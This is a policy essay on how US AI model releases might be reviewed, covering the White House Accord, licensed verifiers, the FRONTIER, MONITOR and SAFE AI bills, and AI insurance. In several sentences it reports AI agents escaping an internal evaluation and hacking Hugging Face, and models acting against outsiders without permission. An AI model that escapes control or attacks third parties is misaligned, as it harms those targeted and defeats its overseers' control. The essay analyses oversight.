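In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described in December a Senate bill that would require approval before any advanced model's release. They wrote that the bill was "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". In August, Sexton had similarly called a standing government veto over releases "already the status quo".

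The events of the summer give this some support. Lutnick said he had approved Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely after the administration approved it. When the White House asked in September for new models to be withheld from UK AISI, it also assumed that American officials would normally test them first.

The White House rejects the description, and it has a good argument based on the order, since no rule requires a developer to ask for approval. Anthropic launched Fable without approval, and officials stepped in only after someone complained. Sexton's word, "veto", is closer to what happened. After June, though, a cautious developer might well wait for a signal from Washington before launching, and outsiders could not easily distinguish that from approval.

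A developer that refused a request and launched anyway would settle much of this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried it that summer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that relies mainly on the companies to check themselves. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

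Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will monitor its models' behaviour, including whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

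The companies therefore had four weeks to hire an auditor and almost two months to adopt the minimum standards. An auditor who starts in January may have little to check a company against, and each company could write standards it already meets.

An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord also needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful ones from being undercut. The lemons problem applies here too, because the public cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

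The Accord could still do some good. A company that has promised the president an auditor would find it embarrassing not to hire one, and an internal team could find problems long before a release. But the announced commitments do not let an auditor delay a release, so the government's informal review remains the only one that can.

### Informal power or a written gate

Informal power lets the government act quickly. Lutnick acted three days after Fable's launch, based on one report. If Amazon's researchers had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, waiting for a hearing might have given attackers weeks to use it. The government could also act without a complete list of what makes a model dangerous, and adjust its decision as it went by restoring Mythos 5 to the operators of critical infrastructure first.

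A law could keep most of that speed by letting officials suspend a model at once, with the suspension lapsing after a fixed number of days unless they produced evidence. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Even on the day it lost Fable, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was set in law, fair and based on technical facts.

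The lack of a written process hurt customers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and firms that had built products on it lost access on a Friday evening with no date for its return. So did a hospital that was using it to find security holes in its own network. Companies can plan around a known 30-day review, but they can do little to prepare for a suspension that may come at any time, for reasons they do not know.

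Political influence is harder to assess. Sexton points out that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable and faced no such order, and asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. He offers no direct evidence of this, and officials gave another explanation. But without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the government can prove whether the company was singled out. Sexton concedes that written rules for review would not keep politics out, since a president could pressure whoever runs the review. Published thresholds and written reasons would make that pressure easier to notice, and an appeal would let the developer challenge it.

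Informal power may also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers found a flaw that Anthropic repaired within about two weeks, which is how safety research should work. If such a report can lead to a partner's product being pulled from the market worldwide, the next company to find a flaw may hesitate to tell anyone, and a company less friendly to the developer may go straight to the government.

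Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department knows which technical features worry it, it could publish them as an export control for all developers. This would not need a new law, since the department could use an existing category for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. The control would still cover foreign access, not safety in general, and a court might decide that using a model over the internet is not an export.

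## Proposals for a binding American review: licensed verifiers, an industry body and federal approval

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written several bills that would put the government's power over AI releases into law. The bills differ most in who would examine the models. Some would use officials, and others would use private firms that the government licenses and the developers hire. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued for private examiners in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019).

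### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield propose dividing a regulator's work between the government and private firms. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, and license firms to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire a licensed firm but could switch to another. The firms would choose their own methods of testing and supervision, so they would compete to find methods that work and cost less. The government would oversee the firms and could revoke the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

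In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators know too little about AI to write detailed rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports licensed verifiers, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up.

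Developers who choose and pay their own verifiers may hire the most lenient ones, leaving strict verifiers without customers. The government could close down verifiers whose clients cause too many accidents, but this works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a combined 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 5 percent chance. After five years, there is still a 77 percent chance that none of the lenient verifier's clients has caused a disaster.

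Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied how a government should reward verifiers in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. They warn that rewards can easily backfire, such as a bounty for each unsafe developer a verifier catches. Developers would learn to behave well under a strict verifier and cut corners under a lax one. The strict verifier would then catch nobody and earn no bounties, so it would stop paying for better tests. Bova and his colleagues would reward verifiers unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

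A simplified version of their argument shows what this requires. Let *g* be the reward, *c* the extra cost of strict testing, and *q* the share of unsafe clients that a lax verifier catches anyway. With a bounty, a strict verifier loses *c* while a lax one earns *qg* on average. With the other scheme, the strict verifier earns *g* − *c*. If the government discovers a share *d* of the lax verifier's misses, the lax verifier earns *g*[1 − (1 − *q*)*d*]. Strict testing therefore pays only when

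*c* < (1 − *q*)*dg*.

If the reward is $10 million, strict testing costs an extra $4 million and a lax verifier catches 30 percent of unsafe clients, the government has to discover more than 57 percent of the unsafe clients the verifier misses. The government therefore needs skilled testers of its own, even if private firms do most of the testing.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied a similar problem at real companies in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

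In the new system, the experimenters assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, which are fine soot and dust. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

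Because the economists assigned factories to the two systems at random, the result is strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. But they changed several things at once, so it is harder to tell how much came from assigning auditors at random and how much from the pooled fees or the repeat visits.

The lesson also may not fully apply to AI. A technician can repeat a smoke measurement with the same instrument, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Random assignment achieves less when only a handful of groups are qualified and several already work with the developers. Still, when their clients chose and paid them, the Gujarat auditors failed at a much easier measurement than any AI verifier will face.

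### State laws that use outside checkers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. Newsom has since signed two laws that prepare for more outside checking, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, or IVOs, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, also uses outside checkers.

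On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that included Hadfield. The experts want the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, which are not yet binding, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap how far companies use AI models to design their own successors. Testing during training would start much earlier in a model's development than the federal reviews of 2026 did.

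A large developer might apply California's standards everywhere, since maintaining one model for California and another for Nevada would be awkward. But Congress can override state laws, and several of the federal proposals would do so.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Developers could choose whether to take part at first, but would later have to take part to release a model in the United States.

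Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes their rules, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals. A similar body for AI could pay engineers well and change its tests quickly, without waiting for Congress.

A single body would also stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, whereas the White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. But developers would jointly fund Hassabis's body, and they share an interest in cheap and easy tests. A company that wants to keep out a new competitor might prefer hard ones. Much would therefore depend on whether the government could reject the body's rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject FINRA's.

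The voluntary phase would give the body time to develop its tests before any release depended on them. The phase might also last indefinitely if the companies and the government never agreed that the tests were ready.

### The federal proposals compared

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state rules on frontier AI for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought overriding so many state laws made it worse than nothing. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised how quickly they had done this, which by its count took seven weeks.

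Other proposals followed in the autumn, including a draft bill from Anthropic. A dash in the table marks a point that is unclear from the accounts of the proposal used here.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a review | Who can block | Time limit | If the reviewer is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A licensed IVO that the developer hires | At least one report every six months, and extra ones on demand or when the risk changes | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which is renewable | The release goes ahead |
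| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Licensed IVOs | — | The federal government | — | — |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The planned release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | — | The release waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary | — | — |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | First release, or release after a substantial change | The government, since release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | The developer may release |
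| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews of the developer and its models | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request | — | The release goes ahead unless a judge stops it |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on the model's risks by the time of release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an outsider every year to check that it follows its safety plan. Only a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must have an independent verification organization (IVO) judge whether the plan is good enough.

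The IVO can see the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and it must consider models in internal use. It sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company cannot ask the IVO to soften it first. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO has 7 more days to judge whether those fixes are enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

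These assessments amount to an audit of the developer, because none of them has to happen before a release. A company could launch a model the day after one report, and the next might come six months later. The IVO must send a supplemental report within a week if it decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but by then people may already be using the model.

The July bill would block a release through an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft did not require a single incident. Under the July bill, a model that helped with a thousand separate thefts of $2 million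 each might never meet the threshold.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the protections for developers. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The Secretary must explain the basis for each order and what would end it. At a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, and the developer can then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

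This would address many of the complaints about the suspension of Fable 5, which came with no public evidence and no end date. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence to justify the Fable order, so a future Secretary might argue that export law still applies.

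The bill handles lenient verifiers much as Bova and his colleagues recommend. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Officials can also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to how technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

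However, the developer still chooses its IVO, and the bill provides no common pool to pay for one. The department would write rules on conflicts of interest, but a verifier may still want to keep a client who can leave. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because someone injured in a disaster could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade more firms to become verifiers, since few could afford to pay for a billion-dollar disaster, but it also gives them less financial reason to be careful.

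The duty to hire an IVO might also take a long time to begin. The department has 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers have up to a year to hire an IVO after the department licenses the first one that can take on a client. Even if the department licensed that IVO as soon as the rules were ready, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one.

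Trahan's office published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July version would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

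### Approval, embedded officials and a judge

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but it would go further and require approval before the release of any advanced model. A favourable report saves a company some trouble under the FRONTIER Act, but it could open a market worth billions if release required approval, so a developer would have a much stronger reason to find an agreeable verifier.

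The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by using government evaluators. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Officials would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, that states such as Utah could add their own safeguards.

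The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal evaluation, so embedded officials would have been closer to them. Still, a review before internal deployment might come after the most dangerous tests. Congressman Ted Lieu introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others. As written, it would probably not have covered the attack.

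The American AI Security Act, which Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is narrower. The NSA would test whether models could help with cyberattacks, as under the June executive order, and also with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reports. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would also require developers to give the government access, but they could release a model without approval and ignore any advice they received, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

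Anthropic's draft makes it harder for the government to block a release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The department could ask only if it foresaw near-term harm on the scale the FRONTIER Act requires (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

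The company's experience with Fable may help explain these limits. A president would find it harder to influence a judge than a Cabinet secretary, but a judge might need time to understand the evidence. If the danger could arrive within hours, it would matter a great deal how quickly the court could issue a temporary order.

### Who bears the cost of delay

Like American drug law before 1962, the American AI Security Act lets a developer go ahead if the government misses the deadline. This gives officials a reason to hurry and protects companies from waiting indefinitely, but dangerous models could get through when the NSA is busiest.

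If five developers each submitted four new models or major updates a year, and each review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have more than three reviews running at once on average, and more when rivals launched at the same time. A review requirement of this kind is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry it out, so the staff and tools have to come first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made the same point in June about another proposal.

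Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, customers must wait if reviewers fall behind, even for safe models. De Mooy's proposal falls between these approaches, because officials must justify holding a model past its deadline. The second 30 days in Gottheimer's bill are a step in that direction.

### Would a review protect the largest developers?

A review can favour incumbents because, as with the Chinese filings, much of its cost is the same for large and small companies. NetChoice, a technology industry group, also objects that audits would put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A start-up with one valuable idea might lose more from a leak than a company with hundreds.

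The bills respond mainly by exempting smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act would require only a few companies to use an IVO, because its thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Anthropic's framework sets lower thresholds of $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers impose confidentiality rules on their verifiers, but only narrow ones.

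These exemptions meet much of the objection, but a company could still train a very dangerous model without an IVO if it had not yet sold anything. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but only if someone in government knew about the danger. As introduced, the bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend it to smaller models as those became more capable.

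Some proposals would do more to keep newcomers out. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to obtain a public charter, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so a small firm could not be sure whether it needed a charter. The framework would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, which could weaken some of today's largest firms.

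### Could developers capture their reviewers?

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Private verifiers could be captured through fees, as in Gujarat, or through friendships and future jobs. A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking that the government, not AI companies, set the safety standards, and that independent audits be mandatory. ARI (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. Government standards would stop a developer from grading itself against its own plan, but a captured verifier could still pass a developer that didn't meet them.

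The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on disclosure to prevent this. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would examine their independence every year. Congress could go further and copy Gujarat more closely by having the government collect the verifiers' fees and assign the verifiers itself. It could collect those fees from large developers in the same way as the fee the bill already charges them to pay for their registration. A developer might then get a verifier who knew little about its systems, so officials would need to choose among qualified firms and leave each in place long enough to learn those systems.

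Government reviewers would not depend on developers for fees, but their superiors might press them for a particular conclusion. The White House has already asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. A president could favour a company that had pleased him or delay one that had not. Private verifiers that could go to court might resist such pressure better. There is a reasonable case for using both, with private firms doing the regular reviews and government testers repeating a random share of them.

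### What would the verifiers check?

Even a verifier with no conflict of interest can fail if nobody knows how to test for the danger. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* uses this problem to support licensing private verifiers. It argues that the tests do not exist yet and that a paid market would draw money and talent into inventing them. The best independent work now comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

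That is plausible, since a firm with steady clients can afford research. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could examine them faster and more independently than a new industry could. Five clients may also be too few to support much competition, and losing one could ruin a verifier.

Competing verifiers would help most if the government could tell whose tests were best. It could give several verifiers the same model, with a flaw known to the government but not to them, and see who found it. This would work for some dangers, such as a planted backdoor, and would expose lax verifiers before a disaster happened. It would work less well for new kinds of failure.

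The FRONTIER Act also treats a model's protections as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the rule for blocking a release, and it is difficult to apply because verifiers must estimate how useful a model is, which government testers have so far avoided doing. The test could also be very lenient. Suppose a model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits but had a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $50 million. The model would pass easily, even if a $5 million safeguard could have halved the risk. A better rule would also require developers to take precautions that cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent.

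The SAFE AI Act leaves the standards to the government, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem because AI is changing so fast. Officials may need much of that time to develop standards worth enforcing. The Commerce Secretary, however, would have emergency powers almost immediately.

### Models that anyone can download

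All of these proposals are weakest against models whose weights are public. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a substantial change that calls for a new risk assessment, but the developer could publish its report on the same day as the weights. An emergency order would cover modified versions of the model and bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but it would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

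Approval before release would be most useful for models with open weights, since it may be impossible to withdraw them later. It would also be hardest on the researchers and small companies that rely on them. A reviewer could at least require stronger evidence for publishing weights than for offering the same model through an app that the developer can switch off.

Binding rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in foreign commerce, but an American official could do little to a laboratory in Hangzhou that ignored an order. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices and out of software that agencies buy. That might protect government networks from flaws in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from using one of them to attack a hospital.

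UK AISI estimates that open Chinese models take four to seven months to catch up, so a block could still give defenders that much time. A 30-day review would use only part of it. But a permanent ban on an American model would gain little once an equally capable one was free to download.

### Prospects in Congress

The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bills' details could still change a great deal. In September, senators were considering a duty for developers to take reasonable precautions, product testing by government auditors, and a role for federal courts in blocking releases, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

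Trump said at the time that existing laws were enough, which suggested he would not sign new ones. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for legislation in the bipartisan interest in AI safety, but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its rules would take effect around the end of 2028.

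## Buyers, insurers and courts: how a market could pay for safety

Even if Congress does nothing, developers have some financial reasons to make their models safe. Customers can buy from someone else, insurers can refuse to cover a careless company, and courts can make it pay for harm. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that governments should use these pressures alongside regulation, but does not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

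They add investors to the list, since investors examine a company's risks before they put money into it. They suggest valuing an investment as

value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected profit, *σ*(*X*) is how much the profit might vary, and *λ* is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose two developers each expect a profit of $10 billion, but the careful one's profit varies by $2 billion and the careless one's by $6 billion. With a *λ* of 0.5, the investor values them at $9 billion and $7 billion, so the careful developer can raise money more cheaply. Tomei and colleagues note that *λ* is low when investors are excited about AI. At 0.1, the values are $9.8 billion and $9.4 billion, and most of the reward for being careful is gone.

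Harm to outsiders affects this calculation only if someone makes the developer pay for it. In one of their own examples, BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and its shares lost more than half their value. Investors then pressed the company to disclose its risks. They had a strong reason to do so mainly because the law had made BP pay for the damage, and their pressure came after the spill.

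### What buyers ask for

When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2 percent of its customers bought them. American car insurers later funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The ratings let buyers compare cars easily, and manufacturers now advertise good ones. But buyers who use the ratings are mostly protecting the people inside the car, and have less reason to pay for a front end that is gentler on pedestrians.

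Something similar is starting for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, audits agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and insures both the companies that sell them and those companies' customers. It offers better terms for safer agents, according to its announcement in Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). The British standards body BSI markets the certificate as a way to win the trust of business customers on its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

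A certificate may cover less than a hurried buyer thinks. Zeltser, who writes about cybersecurity, advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the auditor examined, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the standard's requirements on safety and society. This weakness affects the part of the standard that matters most to people who never chose to use the agent.

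A large enough customer can demand more. Tomei and colleagues cite the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and sets safety, performance and reporting requirements for its suppliers. A government could do the same when it buys AI, and a developer might find it easier to sell the compliant model to everyone than to maintain two versions. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements can keep out smaller suppliers that cannot afford to comply.

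Most business customers have much less power. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, and other developers offer comparable terms. A company that pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $2 million. Even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of developers sell frontier models.

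Copyright is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to cover their business customers against claims that a model infringed someone's intellectual property. Tomei and colleagues think AI companies have made such generous promises to keep up their sales. Customers can evidently get better terms for a risk that worries them enough, such as being sued, but an attack on someone else's hospital usually doesn't worry them that much.

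Most of OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish it by leaving after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents had not attacked them. Total revenue would be a poor guide to whether any left, since a developer can lose some customers over a hack and still grow for other reasons. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to cancel. It asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. Customers looking for a developer with a cleaner record would have had trouble finding one, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also acted against outsiders without permission.

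### How fire insurers paid for safety tests

In 1893, when electrical wiring was new and often caused fires, Chicago held a world's fair with thousands of electric lights. Fire insurers sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the fair's wiring. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory in Chicago with the insurers' support, and in 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

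Manufacturers paid UL to test their wires, switches and fire doors, and products that passed could carry its mark. Builders who used marked products could get insurance more easily, so they asked for them, which gave manufacturers a reason to submit their products for testing. The insurers wanted strict tests because they paid when a building burned down. The private auditors in Gujarat had no such reason to be strict, since they lost no money when a factory polluted.

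Electrical fires suited this kind of testing because they were common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them, and engineers could overheat the same kind of wire as often as necessary. A bad switch in one house also did not start fires in many others on the same day. Even with these advantages, insurers relied partly on governments. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, but its model safety codes became binding only when state and local governments adopted them.

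### What insurers offer for AI

A few insurers now offer a similar bargain for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, agrees with a customer on how accurate an AI system should be and pays if it does worse. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors before they cover it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, calls this a de facto audit. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that Cowbell, another insurer, plans to sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. It would cover losses when an AI agent exceeds its authority, exposes data or sends payments to the wrong place.

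An insurer of this kind has a better incentive than an auditor who earns the same fee whether or not the system later fails. But it will only look for failures it might have to pay for, and these policies are small. Munich Re and AIUC cover up to $50 million, and Armilla, a specialist in AI, covers up to $25 million. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, although one person said the true figure was much lower. The largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, according to George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, but he told the Wall Street Journal that such cover does not exist.

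Meanwhile, many insurers want to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They remove cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Some insurers may never use these exclusions; AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay if a claimant merely alleged that AI was used.

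Exclusions may not make companies less careful. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers now cover is "silent", meaning the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Under such a policy, a company that supervises its agents closely can pay the same premium as one that does not, and both expect the insurer to cover their losses. With an exclusion, a company bears its own losses and has more reason to prevent them. But it also loses an insurer that might have inspected its systems, and a small company may take a risk that it could never pay for. CSIS worries more that businesses will stop using AI, since many will not do anything they cannot insure.

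### Why rare, shared losses are hard to insure

Insurers can have trouble seeing how their customers use AI, and they have little data on what it costs when something goes wrong. CSIS lists losses ranging from the C$812 that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. More data would help insurers estimate such losses, but it would help much less with losses that happen to many customers at once.

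Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay out about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so it can manage with a modest reserve.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model and lose money only when that model fails. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. It would have to keep $1 billion available to earn perhaps a little more than $10 million a year in premiums. Like a government trying to spot lenient verifiers, it would also learn very little from experience, because many years could pass without a claim even if its premiums were far too low.

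Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Governments have backed insurance when private insurers would not cover such losses. The United States has done so for nuclear plants since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare similar backing for AI. Government backing could make insurance available, but taxpayers would bear part of the loss. Developers would then have less reason to prevent a disaster, unless the government charged them for the protection or required safeguards in return.

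Insurance against cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. That market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on their customers' security. Insurers may even have financed more attacks by paying ransoms. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) suggests that rules requiring companies to disclose AI risks and incidents would help insurers price more of those risks. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, adds that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law is clear about who is liable. Both of them favour licensed verifiers, but this point doesn't depend on that proposal, because an insurer cannot set a premium without knowing whether its customer would lose in court.

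### How courts could make developers pay

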